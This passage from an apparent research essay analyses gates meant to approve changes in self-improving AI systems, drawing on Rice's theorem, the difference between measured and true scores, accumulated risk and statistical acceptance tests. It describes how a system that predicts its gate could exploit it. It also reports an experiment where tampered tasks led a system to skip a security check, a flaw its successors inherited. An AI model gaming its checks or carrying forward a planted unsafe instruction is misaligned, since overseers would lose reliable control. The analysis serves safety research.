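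Keeping the gate's code secret makes a bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists. A system can also learn to predict a secret gate's decisions from the gate's past decisions. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person, since such a gate is not a program.

### How much the theorem excludes

For a fixed p, whether q is an improvement depends only on what q computes, so Rice's theorem already implies that no program can recognise improvements in every case. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem is close to a restatement of this. They think they add the explicit construction of the bad candidate, the result about search, and the conditions under which guarantees become possible again. The result about search adds less than they suggest, since it follows from the first theorem in a few lines. The explicit construction is more useful because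 it shows how a system that can predict its gate's decisions could exploit the gate.

The theorem rules out only a gate that is right about every program. A gate can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. A more useful sound gate accepts only changes that come with a valid proof that they are improvements.

A check that accepts only changes it can prove are improvements must miss infinitely many improvements. Let q be a program that outputs 1, so that q improves on p exactly when p does not output 1. If every such improvement had a proof, we could find out whether any program p outputs 1 by running p while searching for a proof that it does not. One of the two would always succeed, but Rice's theorem rules out any such method. The method would also work if the check missed only finitely many improvements, because we could add those to a list of exceptions. A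 system can tolerate these misses if it needs only some of the good changes.

### Time limits and falling true scores

Guarantees are possible again if the gate measures only what a program does in a limited time. Suppose a program now scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and the searcher considers a fixed number of proposals, each generated within a time limit. The searcher can then run every proposal for T steps and return the first that beats p. The earlier trick fails because q would have to run the searcher, which takes more than T steps, so q would score 0.

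These guarantees apply only to the measured score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which that score rises every time while the true score falls. Here is their construction for ten tasks, where the measured score counts only tasks solved within the time limit:

| Updates accepted | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
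| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes the agent faster at one task and unable to do another. No program in the series tries to predict the gate, so the problem does not depend on cheating. Occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit would reveal the lost abilities. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar case in practice, a study in which the scores used to accept changes rose while correctness by an outside measure fell.

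### Weighing gains against accumulated risk

Even when it is uncertain whether a change is safe, an automated check can compare the expected gain with the risk. Suppose a system is worth 100 units and each change adds 2, but each also has an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking an essential property, which would make the system worthless. Accepting the first change raises the expected value from 100 to 0.99 × 102 = 100.98, so it is worth the risk. After 49 changes, a system that still has the property is worth 198. Another change would leave the expected value at 0.99 × 200 = 198, because the same 1 per cent risk now applies to a more valuable system.

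A check based only on each change's 99 per cent chance of success would keep accepting changes, but the probability that 100 such changes all leave the property intact is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

Correlation between the errors can change these figures greatly. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the gate has a blind spot. If it does, each accepted change has a 10 per cent chance of breaking the property, and if it does not, no change breaks it. Each change still carries a 1 per cent risk overall, but the probability that the property survives 100 changes is now:

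0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

Observed failures are also more informative in this case. After finding one broken change, we should put the risk that the next one is broken at 10 per cent, because we now know that the gate has a blind spot. If errors were independent and had a known probability, the risk would still be 1 per cent.

Correlation between faults can also increase the overall risk. If exactly one of 100 changes contains a fault and nobody knows which, each has a 1 per cent chance of containing it, but accepting all 100 is certain to break the property. A second gate adds no protection if it misses the same faults as the first. If it caught 99 per cent of the faults the first one misses, it would cut the independent risk to 0.01 per cent per change, and the property would survive 100 changes with probability 0.99.

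A single fault can also affect many later versions. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tampered with the test tasks given to the system from *Hyperagents*. The system added an instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on clean tests.

### Limiting the total risk

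Designers rarely know how errors are correlated, but the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to limit the chance of error across a whole series of changes. One of its rules allows the kth test an error rate of 0.05/(k(k + 1)). These rates never add up to more than 0.05, so the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most 5 per cent. The errors need not be independent, but each test must be valid given everything that happened before it, and the system must be unable to rewrite the gate.

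The test works like a series of bets on randomly chosen tasks. A bettor starts with $1 and, before each task, stakes half of their money at even odds on the new version. The bettor wins if only the new version solves the task and loses if only the old version does. Otherwise, the stake is returned. If the new version is no better, the bettor cannot expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $40 is at most 1 in 40. The first test allows an error rate of 1/40, so the gate accepts the change if the bettor reaches $40, which ten wins in a row from the start would achieve. The tenth test requires $2,200, or nineteen wins in a row from the start.

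Later improvements therefore need much stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues calculated how often one version of the test would accept a modest but real improvement within 512 comparisons. It would do so 28.7 per cent of the time at an error rate of 5 per cent, but only 4.6 per cent of the time at the lower error rate allowed for the tenth test. At that lower rate, no test limited to 512 comparisons could accept the improvement more than 14.6 per cent of the time.

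Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, instead limit the expected share of accepted changes that are harmful. They compared several gates over 30 rounds, using three sets of tasks and two language models. The averages were:

| Gate | Accepted changes that were not improvements | Final gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts any higher score | 45.6% | 23.6 |
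| Tests each change separately | 1.1% | 22.4 |
| Limits the chance of any error in the whole run | 0% | 2.8 |
| Limits the share of harmful changes | 2.8% | 24.8 |

The first gate did badly because a new version that is no better than the old one will still score higher nearly half the time by luck. The third gate accepted only three changes across all the runs. The fourth did best overall, but its lead over the first was only about one point, so many of the bad changes must have done little lasting damage to the score. Its proven guarantee is much weaker than its results. With the settings used, the theorem guarantees only that, on average, at most 30 per cent of accepted changes will lower the score by 10 points or more. That may be acceptable for a score that can recover, but not for a safety property that a single change could destroy.

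Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, calculates how many safe changes a gate rejects when it must strictly limit the unsafe changes it accepts over a very long run. Suppose the gate scores each change, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves, with the safe average one standard deviation higher. To accept only one in a million unsafe changes, the gate needs a threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average. This is 3.75 above the safe average, so only about 87 in a million safe changes pass. A sound verifier that could prove half of the safe changes safe would accept 500,000 of every million.

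Scrivens proposes a verifier that accepts only small changes. If a system is safe by a margin m, and a change of size s can shift its behaviour by at most L × s, then every change smaller than m/L is safe. This works only if the designers know m and L.

The figure of 87 also assumes that the evidence about each change never improves. If the bell curves overlap because of random noise in the tests, running 25 times as many tests would reduce the noise to a fifth and put the averages five standard deviations apart. The gate could then accept about 60 per cent of safe changes at the same error rate. More tests would not help with a fault the tests cannot detect, such as the removal of the markers a score depends on.
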